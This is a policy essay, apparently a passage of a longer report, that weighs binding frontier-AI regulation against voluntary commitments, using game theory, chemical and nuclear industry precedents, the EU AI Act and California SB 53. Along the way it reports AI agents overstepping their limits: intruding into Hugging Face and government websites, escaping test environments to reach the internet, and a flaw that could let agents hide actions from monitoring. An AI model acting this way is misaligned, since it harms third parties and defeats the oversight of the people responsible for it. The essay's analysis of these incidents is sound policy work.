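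Most other disclosures were much slower. The four incidents that OpenAI added to its list in October all happened in June, and it discovered three of them only in August or September. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. At least one incident became public without OpenAI's help, when Reuters reported that the company's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, according to MacDonald (2026) in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

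On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary procedure for disclosing such behaviour. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a little more investigation within 12, but has set no deadline for complex ones. The Hugging Face intrusion would have counted as complex. OpenAI also decides which cases to publish.

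### How strong the premises are

The incidents support some premises of the argument far better than others, and the best supported is that harm falls on people who never accepted the risk. Neither Hugging Face nor the operators of the government websites had agreed to be targets. Even the ChatGPT users whose images the agents moved had agreed only to let OpenAI train models on their data, and the company conceded that this didn't cover what the agents had done.

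There is also good evidence that developers know more than outsiders. They hold the logs, so the public learns of an incident when a company discloses it, a victim speaks up or a journalist finds out. But developers often don't know enough either. OpenAI took months to find many of its incidents, and it is searching around 50 petabytes of data for more. A law that required companies to report only what they already know would leave many incidents unreported, and might reward companies for not looking.

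The evidence is mixed on whether potential victims can protect themselves. The agents got into Hugging Face partly by using login details anyone could have found online, so better security would have made the intrusion harder. Several American banks are reportedly restricting what their own agents can access. But the website with the hospital data refused the agent and still lost the data. California argues that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. This is a claim about fairness, which could be right even if everyone could afford better security.

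How well people can protect themselves also depends on the danger. Anderljung and colleagues noted that AI could help defenders of computer systems more than attackers, if the defenders find and fix flaws first. They also suggested that companies that make DNA to order screen for dangerous sequences, which would protect even people who have never heard of these companies. The public could do much less about a new pathogen that got past this screening.

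The case for strict rules depends most on the premise that the harm could be catastrophic, but this is also the premise with the weakest evidence. The 2026 incidents show that developers sometimes lose control of capable agents, but it is hard to say how likely such a failure is to kill large numbers of people. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He knows the technology well, but nobody can check his estimate against past cases, as an insurer can when estimating the risk of a house fire.

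Many smaller harms are hard to reverse, though. A business may be able to restore deleted records from a backup, but it can't make a stranger forget private data, and a developer can't take back model weights once people have copied them.

### A game with two developers

A simple model makes the premise about competition easier to assess. Suppose two developers each decide whether to keep their safeguards or cut them. Cutting saves time and money, so a developer that cuts alone gains a lead. If both cut, neither gains a lead, and both face a higher risk of accidents. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is developer A's result and the second is developer B's, and higher is better.

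| | B keeps safeguards | B cuts safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps safeguards | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A cuts safeguards | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps its safeguards, A gets 4 by cutting its own and 3 by keeping them. If B cuts, A gets 2 by cutting and 1 by keeping. A does better by cutting whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so game theorists say that cutting dominates. Both developers therefore cut and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had kept their safeguards. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and promises don't solve it, because A gains by breaking its word even if it knows that B will keep its own.

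A penalty can solve it. Let $p$ be the chance that an authority catches a developer that cuts its safeguards, and let $F$ be the fine, in the same units as the table. A developer that cuts can then expect to lose $pF$. Keeping is better against a rival that keeps if $3 > 4 - pF$, and better against a rival that cuts if $1 > 2 - pF$. Both conditions reduce to

$$pF > 1$$

If the expected penalty is greater than 1, keeping safeguards dominates. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the fine must be more than 4. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, a fine above 2 is enough. But if the fine is below 1, no amount of inspection is enough, because $p$ can't be higher than 1. The fine matters relative to the gain from cutting safeguards, so a sum that would ruin a small firm may do little to deter a frontier developer. In the OpenAI case, California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each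 defendant and a court order, which may matter more.

This calculation assumes that developers respond to the average outcome and that the authority can fine them all. If it cannot fine B, perhaps because B operates in another country, A still complies because of the fine but gets a payoff of 1 while B gets 4. Anderljung and colleagues suggested applying the rules to any model that people in a jurisdiction can use, wherever the developer is based, since companies are unlikely to give up a large market. That would work less well for a model that a company uses only internally, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

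Now suppose both developers care more about a safe industry than a temporary lead, perhaps because an accident at either company would turn the public against both.

| | B keeps safeguards | B cuts safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps safeguards | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A cuts safeguards | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now prefers to keep its safeguards if B does, since 4 is more than 3. If B cuts, A still prefers to cut, since 2 is more than 1. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It has two stable outcomes, one in which both developers keep their safeguards and one in which both cut them because neither trusts the other. If $q$ is A's estimate of the chance that B will keep its safeguards, A should keep its own when

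$$4q + (1-q) > 3q + 2(1-q)$$

which means when $q$ is more than one half.

Here verified promises could be enough without any fine. If an auditor both companies trust confirms that B is keeping its safeguards, $q$ rises towards 1 and A has good reason to keep its own. An unchecked promise helps only as much as A already believes B. Trust also becomes harder as the industry grows. Suppose one developer cutting its safeguards is enough to make the others want to cut theirs, and each rival has a 90% chance of keeping its safeguards. With one rival, A can be fairly confident. With seven rivals acting independently, the chance that all keep their safeguards is $0.9^7$, or about 48%, so A should cut its own.

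### Which game are the companies playing?

Judging by what they say, frontier developers are playing the assurance game. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed steps to slow AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). One of Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay also depends on its rivals being careful. A developer in an assurance game should make conditional promises like this, although Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that Altman has criticised companies that promise to be responsible only if others are.

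However, a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would make the same statements, since it also wants its rivals to slow down. The companies' current behavior doesn't help much either. Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment research, has said that the industry hasn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed". A company in a prisoner's dilemma might keep scaling anyway because cutting corners is its best option whatever its rivals do, while one in an assurance game might keep scaling because it doesn't trust its rivals. To tell the games apart, we'd need to see what companies do once they can reliably check on one another. The Accord's external auditors might provide a first test, if they report enough for competitors to rely on.

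Neither game fits the incidents especially well. Both assume that a developer knows whether it is cutting its safeguards, but OpenAI seems not to have noticed for months what some of its agents were doing. California alleges that the company ignored or missed warning signs because it put growth ahead of safety, which would be a failure of incentives. Some of the problem may just have been poor monitoring of a new technology. A penalty could still help by giving companies a reason to monitor better. But if the authority learns about incidents mainly from the companies' own reports, a heavier fine for each incident gives them a reason to report less, so $p$ falls as $F$ rises. A sensible law would punish concealment more heavily than a promptly reported incident.

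Companies probably also differ. If six would keep their safeguards as long as everyone else did, and a seventh would cut its own regardless, the seventh can lead the others to cut theirs too. An expected penalty above 1 addresses this, because it makes keeping safeguards the better choice in both games. A government that doesn't know which game it faces therefore has some reason to prefer binding rules, although this argument leaves out the rules' drawbacks. Both games also leave out the public's losses. Two developers could both keep safeguards they consider adequate and still expose the public to more risk than it would accept.

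### Is the risk too uncertain to legislate on?

Someone who accepts most of this can still object that nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is, and that legislators shouldn't impose duties based on guesses. Legislators face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", because acting too early may fix the wrong rules in place, while waiting for conclusive evidence may mean waiting until a disaster happens.

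Supporters of binding rules can reply that governments often act on small probabilities when the possible loss is large. A hypothetical rule that costs $1 billion a year and is meant to prevent a $1 trillion disaster would pay for itself if it lowered the annual chance of the disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points. But nobody can show that a given AI rule would lower the chance by that much, or even that the chance was that high to begin with. Supporters can't settle the matter by assuming a bigger disaster, because a large enough loss would justify almost any rule.

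In a shorter account of the 2023 paper, also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager admitted that the probability of dangerous capabilities in the next generation of models was "ambiguous". They thought it high enough to justify targeted rules but didn't say how high. The longer paper makes a better argument, based on timing. Setting up a regulator, hiring experts and writing standards takes years, while AI develops quickly, so a government that waits for certainty will probably act too late. The paper also warns that premature rules could become outdated and hard to change, or could hinder safety research.

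The most convincing reply is that a law can begin by requiring information. In the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Paper launch*, co-author Jess Whittlestone recommended that governments first find out where frontier development is happening and what the companies' tests show. She wanted Britain to work towards mandatory reporting for companies that train models above a certain amount of computing power, together with the ability to audit them. A reporting duty suits the evidence dilemma because it produces the evidence that legislators lack. It also removes an unfair advantage for the companies, which can now argue that there is too little evidence for regulation while holding most of that evidence themselves.

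OpenAI's voluntary reports show why it matters who chooses what to report. The company said that its first six reports described individual cases and should not be taken as evidence of how often its models misbehave. But legislators need to know how often this happens. A law could require every developer to report all incidents above a certain level of severity, including those in training and testing, along with how much its agents had run. A regulator could then calculate incident rates, compare them across companies and see whether they were falling. Several years of complete reports with only minor incidents would weaken the case for stricter rules.

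But a reporting duty does not stop an agent from breaking into anything, and good records of earlier incidents will not help much if the first catastrophe comes with little warning. Companies may also resist. California claims that OpenAI answered its subpoenas (legal orders to hand over evidence) with little more than published material and redacted messages. A reporting law therefore needs its own penalties and officials who understand what they receive. Requiring prior approval is much harder to justify at this level of uncertainty, which is why Anderljung and colleagues wanted evidence of potential large-scale harm before governments considered it.

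### Does attention to catastrophe displace present harms?

AI already hurts people. Criminals use it for scams and blackmail, people use it to make intimate images of others without their consent, and officials may rely on biased systems to make important decisions. Legislators have limited time and regulators have limited staff, so if they concentrate on disasters that may never happen, the people suffering now may have to wait for help. The objection is also political, because a company might prefer a debate about future catastrophes to one about the harm its products do today.

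Anderljung and colleagues replied that governments should urgently address the risks of current systems too, and that frontier rules should add to this work. They noted that many of their proposals, such as risk assessments and outside scrutiny, could also apply to existing models. The two aims are therefore compatible in principle, though governments may not find time for both.

There is some evidence that attention does shift. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, while keeping scams and intimate images. They narrowed it to complement other work, such as that of a new United Nations panel. A legislature that makes the same choice can't assume that someone else will deal with the harms it leaves out.

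The events of 2026 make the choice less stark, because the same failures of control that people fear from future AI are already exposing private data and damaging other organisations' systems. A law that required companies to monitor their agents, report intrusions and tell victims quickly would be useful even without a catastrophe. It would do little for someone whose landlord or employer relies on a biased model that works as its developer intended, and that person would still need other laws.

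## What is the case for relying on voluntary commitments for longer?

Someone can accept that frontier AI is dangerous and still think that governments should wait before making binding rules. A poor law may do lasting damage, and companies that are free to experiment may learn which safeguards work. Companies also showed in 2026 that they will sometimes stop work on their own models without being legally required to.

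### Five arguments and their replies

Early laws can lock in practices before anyone knows which ones work. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes a cycle, repeated from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at a technology, then fear it, then legislate. Legislators have to guess where the technology is going, and wrong guesses are corrected slowly because changing an American regulation now takes so many steps that agencies avoid it. Dickinson would rather rely on existing general law, such as negligence and fraud law, which judges can adapt case by case. He thinks new laws about technology should be "rare, modest, and general".

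Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that many thresholds for deciding which models to regulate predate reasoning models, which get much of their ability from extra training after the main run. Those thresholds would have missed reasoning models, although these models were plainly at the frontier. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly warned in May against rigid rules that could stifle AI before anyone understands its benefits. In October, Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the Accord "in many ways a positive step".

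Ball's example is a good argument against one kind of threshold, but he still supports legislation. His proposal depends on a statute, and he would regulate companies instead of individual models, since companies change more slowly than their products. He also thinks it unjust to leave all the work to the police and courts after the harm is done, at the taxpayer's expense. California's lawsuit against OpenAI tests Dickinson's approach by applying the old idea of a public nuisance to AI agents, but the state did not sue until four months after the Hugging Face intrusion.

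One argument for waiting is that voluntary commitments let companies test safety practices before legislators make them binding. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written from the Paris summit in February 2025, Peter Wildeford described such commitments as a normal stage in making safety rules. A company writes its own policy, then groups of companies promise governments something similar, and the practices that prove workable become standard in the industry. If some companies still don't follow them, or if the practices aren't enough, legislators can copy them into law and add to them. Aviation developed this way over several decades. Legislators who skip this stage may end up with something like America's National Environmental Policy Act, whose reviews have held up clean energy projects for years.

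Wildeford adds that voluntary commitments can have legal force before any law requires them. When a court decides whether a company was negligent, it often looks at what similar companies do, so a safeguard that most developers adopt can become part of the standard all of them are held to.

Wildeford also gives the main objections. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance and withdrew the promise in 2025. Competition rewards companies that cut corners. Pennsylvania's legislators learned from a dam failure that killed 78 people in 1911, but legislators may not get a second chance after an AI catastrophe. AI may also move too fast for a process that took decades in aviation. He therefore calls voluntary commitments a beginning and expects stronger measures to follow.

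The trial is also useful only if people can learn from it. Developers have been trying out safeguards under public promises since July 2023, but they publish too little for outsiders to compare the results. Wildeford sets no end date for the trial, but his test is whether companies widely follow the best practice. By that test, the failure of so many Seoul signatories to publish a safety framework favours legislation.

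Compliance costs are a more familiar objection. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over far more revenue than a start-up can, and Dickinson expects the largest companies to shape the rules to suit themselves. Ball notes that a threshold set at today's frontier will cover many smaller firms' models in a few years. Legislators can partly address this by exempting smaller companies, as California does from its heaviest duties. Voluntary standards can create the same problem, because if courts treat the biggest developers' practices as the measure of reasonable care, a start-up may have to meet a standard it didn't help write.

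Strict rules in one country might also let another take the lead. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). An article in Fortune (2026) argues more carefully that no government can credibly restrain its own companies unless China and other AI powers accept comparable commitments. But the same article calls restraint by a single company "a strategic liability", so this objection counts against voluntary commitments too. A company that pauses loses ground to foreign rivals whether or not a law made it pause. A law at least applies to its domestic rivals too, and can cover foreign developers that want to sell in the same market, though only an international agreement can cover the rest.

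Finally, a legal minimum may discourage companies from doing more. Once a statute defines what is enough, managers can point to it when their staff ask for stronger safeguards. But voluntary programmes can have the same effect. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox's 2000 study of the American chemical industry, notes that a company accused of causing damage can cite its membership of such a programme as evidence that it followed accepted practice.

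Nuclear power shows that firms don't always stop at the legal minimum. American plants must obey the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but they also accept inspections by an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the NRC's chair as saying that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

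### What companies did without a law in 2026

After the Hugging Face intrusion in July, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. The pause lasted two weeks and covered the training that prepares models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

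In September one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it tested whether teams of its own agents could break out of their test environments. They could, and some moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI patched the weaknesses they found and barred internet access during frontier training, as NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports.

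OpenAI also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Anthropic also promised to admit outside evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to do the same, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026).

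These decisions are evidence that companies sometimes put safety ahead of a launch date. Delaying a flagship model costs money, and the September pause led to real repairs. But OpenAI alone decided when it was safe to resume training, which it did on 1 October and announced on 23 October. The day before the announcement, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research had reported several new vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

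### Why did they stop?

Incidents explain the pauses best. ANI's figure of 11 days puts the start of OpenAI's September pause at about the 20th. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) dates the model's escape to the 20th as well. OpenAI announced the pause several days after it began, and hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. If OpenAI's dates are right, the company was reacting to the escape, not the publicity.

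Earlier commitments probably played some part. OpenAI's safety framework sets a "critical" level of capability, and on 7 August the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached it. It then paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). The framework seems to have worked as intended. Anthropic's behaviour is evidence against the influence of commitments, because it dropped its general pledge to pause in February and still paused some of its work six months later.

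Fear of legislation is harder to assess. The companies had reason to expect some government action. Lawfare reported in July that the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model, and that the White House had put similar pressure on OpenAI, although the government later lifted both restrictions. On 3 September the sponsors of three state laws called the summer's incidents "a warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). By November several bipartisan bills were before Congress, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

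But in the week OpenAI announced its pause, the president was promising not to slow the industry down, so the threat of a strict federal law can't have been very strong. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have also asked for tighter rules, most recently on 30 November, when they cited their own pauses (Grande, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, 2026). They may want a law that suits them. In June, before the incidents, one frontier developer published a blueprint for a federal law that would adopt the main state laws and then pre-empt the states (Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026).

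If incidents were the main cause of voluntary restraint, a weakness of this approach is that companies tend to act after something has gone wrong. It also depends on the company noticing the problem, and OpenAI was often slow to notice.

### Responsible Care

Other industries have relied on voluntary commitments for much longer. The trade association of American chemical manufacturers launched its Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%.

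Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing their waste but let each one choose its own target, much as the Seoul commitments let each developer choose its own thresholds. Companies assessed their own progress every year. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not done so by the time of King and Lenox's study.

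King and Lenox compared members with non-members, using the emissions reports that American factories have had to file since 1987. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms over ten years. Some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, so they weighted each one by its toxicity. If facility $i$ releases $e_{cit}$ pounds of chemical $c$ in year $t$, then

$$E_{it} = \sum_c w_c\, e_{cit}, \qquad RE_{it} = E_{it} - E^*_{it}$$

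The weight $w_c$ is 1 divided by the number of pounds that triggers emergency action after a spill. That number is 1 for arsenic and 5,000 for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. $E^*_{it}$ is the amount expected from a facility of the same size in the same line of business. A facility with a positive $RE_{it}$ pollutes more than its peers, and a company improves when the average $RE_{it}$ of its facilities falls.

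Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. In the main analysis, members also improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but that method relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' improvement, but weak evidence that it slowed their improvement.

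The industry's total emissions, weighted in this way, fell by nearly half over the ten years. The industry improved faster after 1990, but the programme's members did not, so the overall fall does not show that the programme reduced their emissions. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have had more effect on non-members, by drawing public attention to them. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, and that the study did not cover accidents.

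They concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. The trade association later replaced its codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

### Nuclear power

INPO also began after an accident. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and a panel appointed by President Carter recommended an industry safety body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Membership is voluntary, but every company operating a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has always belonged.

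Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* reports that INPO inspects its members' plants and once a year privately shows their chief executives a ranking from best to worst. If a company still refuses to improve, INPO can tell the NRC. INPO had done so twice by the time of King and Lenox's study, and in one of those cases the NRC shut the plant down.

Members also have a financial reason to care about one another's safety. Devanney points out that the plants in effect insure each other under the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law on nuclear liability. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance.

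Rees judged this system a surprising success in *Hostages of Each Other*, a book on the industry. Camacho reports that the United States has had no nuclear accident since Three Mile Island, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found in 1998 that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns. But this evidence is weaker in one respect than the evidence on Responsible Care. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison, and nobody can cleanly separate INPO's effect from the NRC's. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's own head of strategy credits the industry's improvement mostly to the utilities' staff.

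### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

The two programmes suggest four conditions for effective self-regulation. Two cases are too few to prove that all four are necessary, but the conditions are still useful for judging self-regulation in frontier AI.

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An authority can punish members that fall short | No outside enforcer for the codes | The NRC can shut a plant | Some powers in California and the EU; no federal agency supervises the Accord |
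| Members pay for one another's failures | Through the industry's reputation | Through reputation, liability and insurance | Through the industry's reputation |
| There are few members and they compete little | About 160 members by 1996, in a competitive market | About 27 members, with limited competition | Six Accord signatories, in fierce competition |
| Informed outsiders check compliance | Companies assessed themselves | INPO's inspectors, with the NRC behind them | Pilot reviews; Accord auditors due by 31 December |

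Nuclear power is the industry closest to frontier AI in number of companies. Every major American AI developer except xAI belonged to the Frontier Model Forum in June, according to Lawfare, so an industry body would not have to start from nothing.

Shared reputation only partly substitutes for shared liability. OpenAI's incidents brought scrutiny to the whole industry, which gives its rivals a reason to want it to be careful. But when OpenAI shelves a model, its customers can go to Anthropic or Google, so a rival may gain more from the failure than it loses. Nuclear operators had less to gain from each other's failures, because regulation limited competition between them. AI developers also have no equivalent of the shared liability under the Price-Anderson Act, and creating one would probably take a law.

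Self-regulation in America also lacks reliable government backing. The restrictions on Fable 5 showed that the federal government can stop a model when it wants to, but it acted case by case and lifted the restrictions through informal negotiations. A company can't easily predict what would prompt such pressure, and an industry body can't count on the government to deal with a member that ignores it.

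Even the nuclear industry is finding it hard to bring newcomers into its system. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. Aalo Atomics, one of the others, said it was too early to commit because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee its small reactors. Frontier AI also has new and foreign developers, and the least careful of them have the least reason to join a voluntary scheme.

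Antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, also often limits how far members of an industry can penalise those that break a collective agreement. King and Lenox give this as one reason the chemical association had so little control over its members. AI companies that agree to slow down together run a similar antitrust risk, and they may need legal support to enforce their agreement. In *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) advise them on how to reduce that risk.

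After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, the co-chairman of a presidential commission suggested a body like INPO for the oil industry, in addition to strong federal regulation. Google's Walker (2026) has similarly proposed an industry-backed standards body for frontier AI under federal oversight. The nuclear record supports combining an industry body with federal regulation much better than it supports relying on voluntary commitments alone.

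### Should governments wait, or pass a law they can change?

Most arguments for waiting support a modest law rather than no law. If detailed rules go out of date, legislators can avoid detail or give the rules an expiry date. If compliance costs hurt small firms, legislators can exempt those firms. Wildeford argues instead that waiting produces knowledge that would improve the law, which could justify having no law for a while.

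A made-up example shows how much depends on that claim. Suppose a proposed rule has a 60% chance of being well designed and benefiting society by 5 units a year, and a 40% chance of being badly designed and harming it by 10 units a year. If legislators can't change the rule for ten years, its expected value is 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100, or −10, and they should not pass it. If they can find out after two years whether it works, and repeal it if it doesn't, the expected value rises to 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 20, or 22.

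Suppose legislators wait two years. If the companies' own experiments show whether the rule is a good one, legislators will pass it only if it is, and waiting is worth 0.6 × 40, or 24. That is slightly better than acting at once. If the experiments show nothing, legislators can still pass the rule and review it two years later, but waiting is then worth only 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 20, or 16. With these numbers, waiting is better only if there is more than a 75% chance that the experiments will show whether the rule is good. Different numbers would change that threshold, and a serious accident during the wait would count heavily against delay.

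A law can make it easier to learn from voluntary commitments, as the chemical industry shows. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because factories already had to report their emissions, whether or not their companies had joined the programme. Without those reports, the industry could have pointed to its codes and its falling pollution, and nobody could have shown that members were doing no better than other companies. A duty to report AI incidents would let outsiders compare developers' safeguards in the same way, while leaving companies free to try different ones.

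## How have voluntary commitments been turned into law in Europe and the American states?

The seven companies that made commitments to the White House in July 2023 agreed to keep them "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The White House document doesn't specify which regulations would count, which government would have to issue them, or who would decide. These gaps have some practical importance now that laws cover some of the same issues. California's SB 53 has at least partial counterparts to four of the eight commitments: testing models, sharing information about dangers, protecting model weights and reporting publicly. It has none for marking AI-generated images, rewarding outsiders who find flaws, researching bias or fighting cancer. So a company could argue at most that SB 53 has released it from half of its commitments. Even that is doubtful,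 because the companies made them to the federal government and Congress has passed no equivalent law.

Legislators have built mainly on the later promise, made in Seoul, to publish a safety framework and act on it. CSIS compared nine texts on frontier AI, including six state bills, the EU's code of practice and the Seoul commitments. Under all nine, developers should write a safety framework, publish it in some form, and assess and reduce their models' risks. The texts differ much more in what happens to a company that ignores its framework. The EU sets a general duty and leaves the detail to the code of practice. California and New York require a company to follow its own framework, and Illinois will also require it to hire an auditor.

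### Europe: the duty in law, the detail in a code

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The article doesn't mention safety frameworks, which are covered in the code of practice published in July 2025 under Article 56. Independent experts drafted the code with companies and others. A company that signs its safety and security chapter agrees to write a framework, give the AI Office access to it, and send the office a report on each covered model before putting it on the market. The company has to publish only summaries, and only where that would help people assess or reduce systemic risks. European officials may therefore see much more of a framework than the Seoul signatories promised to show anyone, while the public may see less.

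Signing the code has a modest legal effect. A signatory can rely on the code to show that it meets Article 55, and the Commission has said that it will concentrate on checking whether signatories follow it. A signatory therefore does not have to devise its own method and persuade officials that it is good enough. But the code does not create a presumption of conformity, which would require the authority to start by assuming that the company complies. Under the Act, only a harmonised standard does that, which is a technical standard written by European standards bodies at the Commission's request.

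Breaking the code isn't automatically illegal. If a signatory skips an evaluation that the code calls for, the Commission can fine the company only if it finds that the company infringed the Act, intentionally or through negligence. In practice the company would be in a weak position, because it had agreed to meet its duty by following the code and then hadn't followed it.

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code, arguing that it went beyond what the Act required. Like any provider that refuses, Meta still has to meet Article 55 in some other way. The Commission has warned that companies in this position may get more requests for information and for access to their models. Companies can also sign only part of the code, as xAI did with the safety and security chapter. A company that refuses mostly loses convenience and certainty. One with confident lawyers might even prefer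 to refuse, since officials would have fewer specific promises to measure it against.

For the first year these duties had no fines behind them, and the Commission said it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce them. It can demand documents, and if these are not enough it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask a provider to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. For a provider with annual worldwide turnover $T$, in euros, the maximum fine is

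$$F_{\max} = \max(0.03\,T,\ 15\text{ million})$$

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million, so the 3% applies to every large frontier developer. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets the fine.

The Commission has had these powers for only four months and does not seem to have fined anyone. Providers have until August 2027 to make models already on the market before August 2025 comply with the Act. So far, the main evidence that the European system works is that companies signed the code, and they did so before the Commission could fine them.

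### How California got from SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt was much more demanding. State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have put duties on developers, companies that supply computing power, and auditors, according to CSIS. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. AI companies objected strongly, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

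Newsom then convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) the following June. Their principle was "trust but verify". Companies would manage the risks, since they know the technology best, and others would be able to check their claims. The report therefore emphasized transparency, and also proposed that independent specialists test models.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to carry out these recommendations. An analysis for the California State Assembly described it as "much narrower than its predecessor" and as relying on transparency to make developers safe and accountable. In July 2025, legislators added a requirement that developers hire an outside evaluator, but they removed it before the final vote, leaving a law that relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do.

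The shutdown requirement disappeared too, and none of the newer bills that CSIS examined in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York brought it back. But after the incidents of summer 2026, Newsom signed an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

### What SB 53 added to the promises

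The legislators openly copied what companies already did. The law's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), describe safety frameworks as a practice that the major developers had already established voluntarily. Under the law, a large developer's framework has to cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around the company's controls. The developer has to review the framework at least once a year.

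Besides holding companies to their commitments, SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This matters because a company can use a dangerous model for months before releasing it, or never release it. The summaries are confidential, though, and the law doesn't require developers to assess any particular internal model, only to address this risk in their frameworks.

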